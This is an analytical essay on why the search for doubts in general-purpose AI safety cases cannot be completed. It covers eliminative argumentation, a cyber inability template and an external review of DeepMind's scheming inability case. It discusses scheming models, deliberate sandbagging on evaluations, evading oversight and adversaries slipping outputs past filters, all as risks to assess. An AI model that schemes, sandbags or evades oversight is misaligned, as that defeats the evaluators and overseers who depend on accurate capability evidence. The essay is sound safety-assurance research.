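# Why the search for doubts cannot be completed for general-purpose AI safety cases

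## Safety cases, doubts and general-purpose systems

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Safety cases are common in nuclear power, aviation and rail, and researchers, governments and developers have more recently proposed them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Reviewers look for reasons why a safety case might fail, which engineers call defeaters, or doubts. A safety case deserves trust only to the extent that somebody has searched for doubts and dealt with the ones they found. For a general-purpose AI system, this search has no obvious end. After working through a detailed example in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that these systems are so opaque and open-ended that it is hard to claim any safety analysis is complete.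 They called coping with this "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

### The parts of a safety case

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Other industries adopted it after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance had mostly meant checking a design against rules, which a developer could satisfy without assessing the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the system is instead presumed unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, and a reviewer, preferably an independent one, examines the developer's argument before anyone decides to build, license or deploy the system.

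*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope is the range of conditions under which the argument holds: the version of the system, its safeguards, who has access, and the period covered. It also specifies which later changes the safety case allows for. In the paper's example, a developer offers a model online to anyone with a free account and includes a margin for one year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling. Once the system exceeds its margins, the developer has to write a new safety case.

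Objectives specify what "safe enough" means. In the same sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the annual chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million. Goemans and colleagues instead use the qualitative phrase "no unacceptable risk", because nobody can yet reliably evaluate such figures for frontier AI.

The arguments break the objective down into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check directly against evidence. Evidence can be almost anything observable, such as test results, expert judgements, mathematical proofs or records of procedures. A safety case must also include an explanation of why its evidence is enough, so it cannot consist of test results alone.

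Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases breed false assurance because they are very hard to write well and to review. They also admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Much then depends on how seriously people look for doubts, and the people who write a safety case are badly placed to look because they want it to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends challengers inside and outside the company whose job is to find flaws. It cites an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. One of the people involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

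### Three kinds of doubt

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) sorts doubts by their target. In its example, the claim is that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review that found no ambiguity.

- A *rebutting* defeater attacks the claim itself. Users made errors during trials because they misread the markings.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. The reviewers looked at a design that is not the current one.
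- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. The reviewers had the right keypad and found nothing wrong, but their process was deficient, so a clean result does not show that the markings are clear.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework for building and challenging such arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby count only two kinds and treat inadequate evidence as a form of undercutting. Barrett and colleagues apply this framework to AI but keep all three kinds.

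In the keypad example, the undercutting defeater that matters most for general-purpose AI is that the engineers may have missed a relevant design error. If they did, dealing with every error they identified does not show that they have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. The same doubt applies to any step in a safety case that works through a list.

Goodenough and colleagues built a method, now called eliminative argumentation, on an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon. The idea is that confidence in a claim grows only as people eliminate reasons for doubting it, so a successful test counts only because it removes a particular doubt. If reviewers have identified *n* doubts and eliminated *i* of them, their confidence is written *i*|*n*, read "*i* out of *n*". For the keypad markings, the result is 4|6. The two remaining doubts are that the trials may have had atypical users and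 atypical conditions of use.

The expression 4|6 means that four of six identified doubts have been removed. It is not a fraction or a probability, and its inventors care much less about the six than about the two that remain. They are right, because the total depends on how hard anyone looked. A team that finds twenty doubts and removes eighteen scores 18|20, but quite possibly has a much better safety case than a team that scores 2|2 by thinking of two and removing both. Goodenough and colleagues accept that a critic can in principle go on raising doubts forever, but answer that in practice people stop when no further doubt seems credible. That judgement is only as good as the judges' knowledge of what can go wrong with the kind of system being assessed.

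Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a doubt raises confidence or only restores it to its level before anyone voiced the doubt. If it only restores confidence, a long list of defeated doubts gives no more reason for trust than the developer had at the start. BlackBerry QNX nonetheless used the method for the 2018 safety certification of its operating system and judged that it made the safety case more honest, though the company was assessing its own work.

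### A cyber inability case

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, give an example detailed enough to follow throughout. It is an inability argument, which claims that the system is safe even without safeguards because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it. The first is that the system would give no uplift to attackers who use conventional methods, meaning it would not raise them to the level of more skilled attackers. The second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

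For conventional attacks, the developer starts by listing risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In one, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer needs to know whether the AI system would make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next skill level up. Evaluators cannot observe that directly, so they use proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system. They set a threshold by estimating how well people at each skill level would do. Then they try to get the model's best performance through prompting, tools and extra training, and compare its score with the threshold. If the model scores below the threshold even on the easiest risk models, the developer infers that the harder ones are unlikely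 to be a concern.

None of this works for novel attacks, because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The evidence for the second subclaim therefore consists of monitoring for new kinds of attack, a protocol for revising the safety case when one appears, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. So half of this inability argument rests on a commitment to notice new attacks and react in time, not on any test of inability.

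Goemans and colleagues record eight doubts about their own argument. Five of them show the range:

- A novel attack could do its harm faster than the monitors can notice and respond.
- The developer has strong commercial reasons not to shut the model down, whatever the protocol requires.
- Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models may omit them.
- Evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks that the model does badly on.
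- A hostile state may own better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of vulnerabilities, and get more out of the model than they did.

They suggest conservative thresholds to address the last of these, so that a system that performs somewhat better in the real world than in testing would still not be dangerous.

The keypad problem also arises here. At several points the argument depends on a claim that some list is complete. One such claim is that evaluators not trying hard enough and models deliberately underperforming are the only two key sources of underestimated capability. Another is that the evaluators have identified every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues mark both claims as assumptions without evidence.

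Their template dates from 2024 and does not describe an actual model. Buhl and colleagues already expected that year that other arguments would replace inability arguments as systems crossed dangerous capability thresholds. But arguments from safeguards would have the same difficulty with lists, because a developer has to enumerate the ways around the safeguards and can miss one just as easily.

### What becomes of a doubt

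A doubt can be resolved in three ways. The developer may refute it by showing on closer analysis that it does not hold. If the doubt is sustained, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Or the decision-maker may knowingly accept what remains of it as a residual doubt. Until one of these happens, Barrett and colleagues treat the affected claim and every claim above it as unsupported. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting doubts, calls for a written rationale when a team dismisses a doubt, so that later reviewers can check the reasoning.

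Barrett and colleagues apply this to the subclaim about novel attacks. They suppose that the developer promises to take the system offline within seven days of a new type of attack, allowing one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to shut down. The doubt is that monitoring will not catch every novel attack within a day. They think this doubt would quite likely be sustained, since attackers try to stay hidden and sometimes exploit a vulnerability undetected for long periods. If monitoring cannot detect attacks at all, the safety case fails. If detection is only slightly late and the developer wants to accept the delay as a residual doubt, someone must estimate how severe the resulting harm could be and how likely it is, even though the nature of the attack is by definition unknown. Barrett and colleagues call this a conundrum and do not claim to have solved it.

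They also estimated how likely each of the eight doubts in the template was to be sustained. Seven of the estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent. The eighth was 19 per cent, for the doubt that a scheming model could evade training meant to reveal its hidden abilities. These numbers deserve little weight, because the fifty "experts" behind them were all instances of one small language model, GPT-4o mini, in different roles. Repeated runs agreed closely, which shows that the procedure is stable but not that it is accurate.

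The argument that small doubts add up is stronger. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the argument with seven components, all of them necessary, and asked how sure one must be of each to be 95 per cent sure of the whole. If the components are independent, the answer is the seventh root of 0.95, or about 99.3 per cent. A full safety case has many more components. One drawback is that the calculation gives a more thorough argument, with more steps, a lower score than a thin one, and Bloomfield and Rushby advise against taking the absolute figures at face value. Even so, doubts that look negligible individually can together undermine the conclusion.

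### What makes a system general-purpose

A general-purpose system is one that its developer offers for open-ended tasks, with no fixed list of uses. By contrast, the controller of a car's anti-lock brakes has one function, to regulate brake pressure so that the wheels do not lock. It reads a few sensors, chiefly for wheel speed, and the engineers know what values these can produce. An engineer can go through the inputs, ask what happens if each is missing, late or wrong, and trace the effect on the car.

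*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) uses a similar system, adaptive cruise control, to distinguish useful doubts from useless ones. An engineer can act on the doubt that the safety case omits incorrect sensor inputs, but not on the doubt that some unconsidered factor might undermine it somewhere. Useful doubts are hard to find even in ordinary practice. When eight practitioners developed safety arguments with the help of a language model, about 23 per cent of the doubts came only from the people and about 30 per cent only from the model, so either working alone would have missed many.

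An engineer has no list of inputs to work through for a public chatbot, because the system accepts any text. Its users also decide what it is for after its release, and may use it for homework, legal drafting, medical questions or finding flaws in a network. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for such a system individually. With the brake controller, an engineer can turn the vague worry that somebody has overlooked something into a list of particular failures to check. Much of that worry stays vague for the chatbot, and the developer cannot dismiss it for being vague.

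## What it would mean to complete the search

A "complete" search for doubts could mean three things. The search is exhaustively complete if reviewers have found every defeater that exists. It is complete within a class if they have found every defeater of a stated, bounded kind, such as every way a wheel-speed sensor can send a wrong value. It is complete for a decision if no credible doubt remains that would change that decision, such as whether to release a model to the public.

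A team can complete the search in one sense without completing it in another. Engineers who have found every sensor fault in a brake controller have completed one class of doubts, but they can't yet justify approving the car because they may have missed a fatal error in the controller's software. A team can also be right to approve a car while leaving a hundred small doubts unexamined, if none of them could have changed the verdict.

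### Which kind of completeness a safety case needs

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby use a standard from the theory of knowledge, which they call indefeasibility. A safety case meets it when people have dealt with every doubt they identified and "no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion". The search for doubts therefore has to be complete enough for a decision, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect some residual doubts to remain in every case.

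However, they also write that a case is no longer indefeasible when there may be doubts that nobody knows about. Read literally, this requires exhaustive completeness, which no safety case could achieve because unknown doubts are always possible. The two statements are consistent only if the possibility of unknown doubts is itself treated as a doubt, one that matters when it is credible. That possibility may be remote for an anti-lock brake controller, and the dispute about frontier AI is largely over whether it is remote there too.

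Barrett and colleagues state a stricter-sounding rule, that a safety case is incomplete until its developer has dismissed or accepted all potential defeaters. But nobody can dismiss or accept a doubt that nobody has thought of, so in practice the rule covers only the doubts on the list and doesn't help anyone judge whether the list is long enough. Barrett and colleagues write that reviewers could undoubtedly add doubts to their own cyber example, such as that the fragment considers only monetary harms.

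Completeness for a decision is therefore the sensible target, but it depends on somebody's judgement of which doubts are credible, and experts may not agree. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined how two reviewers scored 172 doubts generated by GPT-4, 75 about an adaptive cruise control and 97 about the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. The reviewers gave each doubt separate scores from 0 to 2 for what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay and why it mattered. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement on each of the three criteria for each system with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The six values ran from −0.024 to 0.442. The lowest was for why the cruise-control doubts mattered, where the reviewers gave the same score to 42 of the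 75 doubts, or 56 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent expected by chance.

These figures probably make the disagreement look worse than it was, because most scores were at the top of the scale and kappa tends to be low when scores cluster like that. The scores also measured how well each doubt was expressed, not how credible it was, and there were only two reviewers. Still, people who differ over whether a doubt makes sense are unlikely to agree on whether it is serious enough to stop a release.

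Established industries leave less to developers' judgement. Barrett and colleagues point out that standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software set out how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so its developers decide for themselves when they have done enough.

### Four conditions for closing a search

Engineers can reasonably close a search for doubts about a system when its domain is bounded, the methods for testing it are mature, its operating history lets them check their list of doubts against past failures, and it stays fixed, so that what they learned about it remains true. General-purpose AI meets none of these conditions, so it seems that nobody can close a search for doubts about it.

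As it stands, that inference is a fallacy. Conditions that are jointly enough to complete a search need not all be necessary, and a system without them might complete it another way. The argument needs the stronger premise that the absence of each condition puts some kind of completeness out of reach. Completing the search may be impossible in principle or only take too many resources, or the search may have to start again.

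| Missing condition | Completeness it blocks | How it blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Exhaustive; also within a class, if inputs define the class | In principle for uses, by cost for inputs |
| Mature test methods | Within a class; also for a decision that rests on a negative test result | By cost, and by a restart when a better method appears |
| Operating history | For a decision | By cost, chiefly in time |
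| Fixed system | All three | By a restart after each change |

Koopman (2025), who works on the safety of self-driving cars, ties a safety case to a specific application in a specific operating environment. He adds that the case for an autonomous system is incomplete until it also covers misuse and departures from that environment. Users of a general-purpose system can always invent new uses after the developer has listed the known ones, so no list of uses is exhaustive. The possible inputs are finite, because a model accepts text only up to some maximum length, but there are far too many to test. A developer can partly address these problems by restricting the scope of the case. A decision can also rest on an incomplete list of uses if there are good grounds for thinking that no unlisted use is bad enough to change it.

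Reviewers can search completely for some classes of doubt. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts doubts from six safety arguments in ten papers into seven categories. One category is logical fallacies, with eighteen subtypes such as arguing in a circle. Reviewers could check for most of these exhaustively, even in a chatbot's safety case, because they concern the written argument, which has a finite number of steps. An exception is the omission of key evidence, which a reviewer cannot detect from the document alone. Gohar and colleagues also warn that a taxonomy drawn from past cases may miss new risks. Theirs comes from physical systems such as small drones, so working through all seven categories would show only that an AI safety case is free of the faults already found in safety cases for other machines.

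Immature test methods prevent a complete search even when the class is well defined. Evaluators may want to find every dangerous cyber skill that a model has. More work on prompting, tools and extra training will uncover more of these skills, but nobody can tell from the result how many are left. When a better method arrives, the old method's negative results become much weaker evidence, and that part of the search begins again. This also prevents completeness for a decision whenever the decision rests on a failure to find something, as it does in the cyber inability case. Even good tests would need other evidence alongside them, since testing alone is insufficient for assurance, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*.

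An operating history gives engineers an independent check on their list of doubts, although it cannot make the list exhaustive, since the next failure may be of a kind that has never occurred. Engineers can count how often systems of the same type have failed in ways that nobody had listed, and so judge how likely an unlisted doubt is to overturn their decision. A developer without such a record has to guess. Building one is mostly a matter of time, because the record grows as people use the system.

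The effect of a change to the system is clearest in an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 paper. Testers rely on a "test oracle", which is whatever they use to judge whether the outcome of each test was correct. Suppose that the evidence for the oracle's soundness is extensive validation on the previous version of the system, and that the requirements have since changed a little. To weigh the evidence *e* for the claim *c*, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false (¬*c*). One measure for this, named after Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

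(P(*e*|*c*) − P(*e*|¬*c*)) / (P(*e*|*c*) + P(*e*|¬*c*)).

The oracle would have performed well on the old version whether or not it can handle the changed requirements. The two probabilities are therefore equal, the measure is zero, and the evidence does not support this claim. It becomes useful again only if the engineers know enough about the structure of the oracle and the requirements to identify what the change did not affect. Likewise, the results of a finished search apply to the version that the reviewers examined, and somebody has to show that they also hold for the next one.

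The four premises rule out exhaustive completeness and make completeness within a class difficult for the classes that matter most. They do not prove that a developer can never reach completeness for a decision. A developer might have found every doubt that matters and be right to release the model, but would lack a good way of knowing this.

### The cost of an unlisted doubt

The seven-component calculation gives an idea of how much this ignorance costs. At 99.3 per cent for each component, confidence in the whole was

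0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952,

or about 95 per cent. Barrett and colleagues also tried a second method, which adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7 per cent make 4.9 per cent, which again leaves about 95 per cent, and this sum is a safe upper limit on the total doubt even if the components are not independent.

Both methods count only the doubts somebody has written down. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that an unlisted defeater would overturn the conclusion, and that this chance is independent of the listed doubts. Confidence then falls to 0.952 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent. More work on the listed doubts hardly helps. Cutting the doubt about each component from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent raises confidence only to about 89 per cent, and settling every listed doubt would raise it only to 90 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident overall, the developer would need to reduce the chance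 of an unlisted defeater to 5 per cent or less, even if everything else were certain.

Nobody knows the real figure for any frontier AI safety case, and it could be much lower or higher than 10 per cent. Barrett and colleagues explain confidence by comparison with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, one can be 95 per cent confident in the next one. The 95 per cent comes from a record of all the forecaster's errors, including those whose causes no meteorologist had considered. A comparable figure for AI would require a long series of safety cases later shown to be right or wrong, and no such series exists.

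Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods of this kind and only one had a positive view. The calculation assumes a single chain of claims. A safety case with several separate arguments for the same conclusion could survive losing one, but only if the unlisted doubt did not also undermine the others.

### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

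One published review illustrates what a developer's own list of doubts can leave out. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. Tests on proxy tasks were meant to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. DeepMind itself listed several defeaters and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future.

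*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes how outside reviewers searched for more doubts about the case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, a long time between releases in this industry. The work took roughly four person-months. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked its scope and logic, modelled the system that the case seemed to assume, and worked out four pathways to harm. They weighed the evidence and searched for counter-examples to the theory behind the argument. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, each a structured argument against a part of DeepMind's case on which the conclusion depended.

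Many of the new concerns were about what the safety case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the claim applied to the language model alone or also to its tools and long-term memory. The case was for "internal deployment", which might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had also not explained what would make the case invalid, even though the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities and DeepMind's engineers were working to improve some of them.

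The reviewers also challenged the theory that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both incidents, a single change passed through ordinary controls and did enormous damage without anyone having to hide anything. This counts against DeepMind's supporting claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm.

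CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so neither shows that a model could do the same on purpose. But if a harmful mistake can pass through ordinary controls, a harmful change disguised as a mistake might too, and DeepMind offered little evidence to the contrary. It labelled its support for the claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper.

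The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They judged the results on situational awareness similarly. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

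The reviewers based their counter-case about human oversight partly on defeaters that DeepMind had already listed. They added that AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than employees, and can produce more output than people can realistically check. In a separate counter-case, they argued that testing the product is never enough without assurance about the organisation and processes behind it.

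A single review can show that a developer's list was incomplete, and this one did. It did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Several concerns were about missing information, which DeepMind might have been able to supply from unpublished documents. The exchange had one round, with some clarification at the start and a chance for DeepMind to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research, and they held it to the standard for a deployment decision. They also judged how useful their own review had been.

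No one can tell from a single review how many doubts it missed. If a second team reviewed the same case independently and raised mostly the same doubts, there would be some reason to think that few remained. If the two sets hardly overlapped, there would probably be many more. Such comparisons depend on good records of how each team found its doubts, but *Defeater Cards* describes current practice as largely ad hoc, with no common standard for reporting.

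### Doubts about an argument and dangers in a system

Looking for flaws in an argument also differs from looking for ways a system can do harm, which safety engineers call hazard analysis or system safety analysis. Graydon and Lehman (2025) raise this point in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a critical survey for NASA. They observe that published examples of "defeaters" are sometimes just failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which ordinary safety analysis should find anyway. They ask, but do not answer, whether the search for defeaters adds to safety analysis or replaces it, whether it works as well as whatever it replaces, and what it costs. Rohlinger and colleagues report the criticism more firmly, saying that generic searches for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

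The taxonomy of defeaters supports the complaint. Gohar and colleagues distinguish defeaters, which target weaknesses in an argument, from the events that engineers trace in a fault tree. Yet one of their examples of a defeater, a drone battery that comes loose in flight, is such an event. Graydon and Lehman mention researchers who faulted a language model for not producing the "right number" of defeaters, and ask what that number is. Without an answer, a long list of doubts may look thorough but include few of the dangers.

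The DeepMind review shows how this can happen. DeepMind had not published a hazard analysis with its safety case, so the reviewers traced pathways to harm themselves and concluded that mundane unreliability could cause severe harm even without scheming. Reviewers who had only looked for holes in DeepMind's argument would probably have considered only scheming, because the argument was about scheming. They could have resolved every doubt they found and still missed other dangers.

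### Whether AI is a special case

A sceptic may object that no argument from evidence is ever complete. Engineers always reason from what they have observed to what they have not, and they still certify aircraft and reactors. On this view, incompleteness should not disqualify safety cases for AI either.

The objection is correct that nobody completes an exhaustive search for doubts about any serious machine. CrowdStrike's update and Knight Capital's trading code were ordinary software with far narrower tasks than a chatbot's, and people still failed to stop the errors in them. Koopman's questions about misuse and unfamiliar environments also apply to any self-driving car. General-purpose AI is an extreme case among difficult systems.

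But the size of the gap and its place in the argument both matter. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. A step that works through a list is deductive only if there is evidence that the list is complete and that what holds for each item holds for the whole. Where engineers do not yet have that evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported claim that amounts to "something missing here", as a constant reminder of the gap. They intend it mainly for the early stages of development, when engineers can still hope to replace it with evidence.

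The engineers of a brake controller can complete the search for doubts about its sensors. The developer of a general-purpose model has no complete list of its uses or abilities, so the placeholder for undiscovered doubts stays in the finished safety case. In the cyber example, it belongs under both the list of risk models and the claim that evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. The conclusion about conventional attacks depends on both. A regulator who accepts a small leap of inference about a brake sensor need not accept the much larger one in the cyber example.

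## Inputs and uses without a fixed boundary

A general-purpose model accepts more inputs than anyone can test and has more uses than anyone can list. Some people also deliberately search for inputs that make it do harm.

A system can have one of these problems without the others. A pocket calculator accepts an enormous number of sums, but it has one use, and hardly anybody gains by making it add wrongly. A kitchen knife has many uses but essentially no inputs. A spam filter has one use, but spammers keep rewriting their messages until some get through. Fixing one problem may not help with another. Listing a model's permitted uses leaves just as many ways to phrase a request, and developers who test more phrasings still do not know what people will use the model for next year.

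Adversaries also make averages misleading. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, express this in a formula for filters that check a model's output. Suppose that adversaries make a share α of all requests, that each gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and that every such output causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per request is then at least

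ασλ,

however rarely the filter errs on ordinary requests. For illustration, let one request in 10,000 come from an adversary who succeeds one time in ten and does $1,000 of damage. The loss is one cent per request, or $10 million over a billion requests. A test on ordinary requests would miss it entirely.

### The operational design domain

Makers of automated vehicles limit the problem by specifying in advance the conditions a vehicle is designed for, such as the type of road and the weather. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD is motorways in clear weather, evidence that the vehicle drives safely there does not show that it can cope with city streets or snow.

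An ODD limits what engineers have to search, even though a camera can produce an astronomical number of different images of the same empty motorway. Engineers can go through the kinds of road, weather and traffic inside the ODD, ask what could go wrong with each, and treat any departure from the ODD as a hazard in itself.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that general-purpose models have no equivalent. She considers evaluating their risks "intractable" without one because they have so many applications. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every domain.

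A definition of the domain as "any text up to the maximum length" is precise, but it excludes almost nothing that a user might type. It also does not sort inputs into kinds with known hazards, so it would not help engineers search for doubts.

### Why size does not settle the matter

A program that sorts numbers accepts infinitely many lists, yet a programmer can prove that it sorts all of them. One such program builds a sorted list by inserting one number at a time into its proper place. A list of one number is already in order, and if the first *k* numbers are in order, inserting the next one leaves *k* + 1 numbers in order. The program can therefore sort a list of any length, and the programmer can prove this without checking any particular list. Programmers have proved much larger systems correct, including an operating-system kernel that Amer and colleagues cite.

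Now take a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the words and fragments of words that it reads. There are

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

possible inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of text. A machine that had tested a billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Still, 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ is a finite number, and the sorting program has infinitely many inputs. The difference is that no known proof covers the language model's inputs.

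Proving a program correct requires an exact definition of a correct result and a way to reason from the program's steps to that result. Nobody has an exact definition of a harmless answer, and nobody wrote the steps by which a language model arrives at one, because those steps depend on billions of numbers set in training. Khlaaf observes that such a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan expect formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such proofs, to struggle with general-purpose neural networks. Engineers have long doubted how practical these methods are even for simpler software.

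Engineers who have no proof can sometimes rely on a system behaving regularly between tested inputs. If a brake controller responds properly at 40 and 60 kilometres an hour and calculates the pressure with a simple, smooth formula, it will respond properly at 50. A slight rewording can change a language model's answer, so evaluators cannot infer its behaviour on untested inputs in the same way.

The case against completeness therefore depends on the limits of the evidence, not on the number of possible inputs. Testing a random sample of ordinary requests supports an estimate of how often the model fails on ordinary requests. But nothing yet justifies generalising from that sample to inputs too rare to turn up in it, or to kinds of input it leaves out. This could change if researchers learned to prove things about trained models or to predict their rare failures.

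### What undecidability proofs show

Some writers go further and argue mathematically that nobody will ever be able to verify such systems. A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program. Alan Turing showed that the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop or run forever, is undecidable. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applies his result to the containment of a superintelligent machine. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. They conclude that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning roughly that its outputs meet a given standard. *The Unverifiability of Artificial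 General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also relies on Rice's theorem.

Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever does harm. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P in isolation and then, if P stops, does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if P stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

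The containment proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must work for all programs, while a safety case covers one system. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey that is pessimistic about containment, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". By Rice's theorem, whether an arbitrary program sorts correctly is also undecidable, but programmers have proved that particular programs do.

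A fixed model with a bounded context has finitely many inputs, so someone with a definition of harm and unlimited time could test them all. Amer and colleagues similarly prove that if outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many can be forbidden, so a filter that blocks exactly those exists in principle. They add that no algorithm can construct such filters from the length limit alone when the underlying policy is undecidable. On the input side, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) cites work on restricted architectures with fixed-length inputs, for which exact evaluation is possible. With 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs, an exhaustive check is still possible in principle but would take far too much computation to carry out.

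The finiteness argument is weaker for agents. According to *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), a language model on its own is a finite object, but a model connected to external memory and tools can in principle carry out any computation. Many current systems are connected in this way. But universal computing power does not by itself make the safety of a particular agent undecidable. Amer and colleagues point out that a proof of undecidability would also have to show that the system can produce the outputs on which the argument depends. If every program the agent writes must stop within a known number of steps, one can run each program in isolation to find out whether it does harm.

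The theorems rule out a universal safety checker, a tool that a regulator could apply to any AI system and always get the right answer. They still allow a justified safety claim about one model, and they set no minimum on how often a filter must err in ordinary use. Melo and colleagues themselves recommend building guarantees into a system's architecture, including a guarantee that it always stops, instead of checking an arbitrary model afterwards. That advice only makes sense if people can prove such properties of particular systems.

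### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

When no proof is available, a developer might still predict rare failures statistically. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, starts from the mismatch in scale between evaluations, which typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, and deployed models, which process billions a day.

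A model can answer the same query differently each time, so Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A query that the model refused during testing might still get a harmful answer one time in a thousand. Estimating this probability can show how close the model came to failing, even in a test with no failures.

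They convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test and compare each with the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that at the top of the range the logarithm of this share, *S*, should fall roughly along a straight line:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

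Here *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. One query in *n* exceeds a score of −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *n* can be much larger than the number of queries tested. If one query in 100 has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 per cent chance, the line predicts that one in 10,000 has at least a 4.6 per cent chance and one in 100,000 at least a 13 per cent chance.

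To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries with a language model, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. For the riskiest single query, they report 72 per cent over a range of test and deployment sizes. These forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, making the risk look smaller than it was. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

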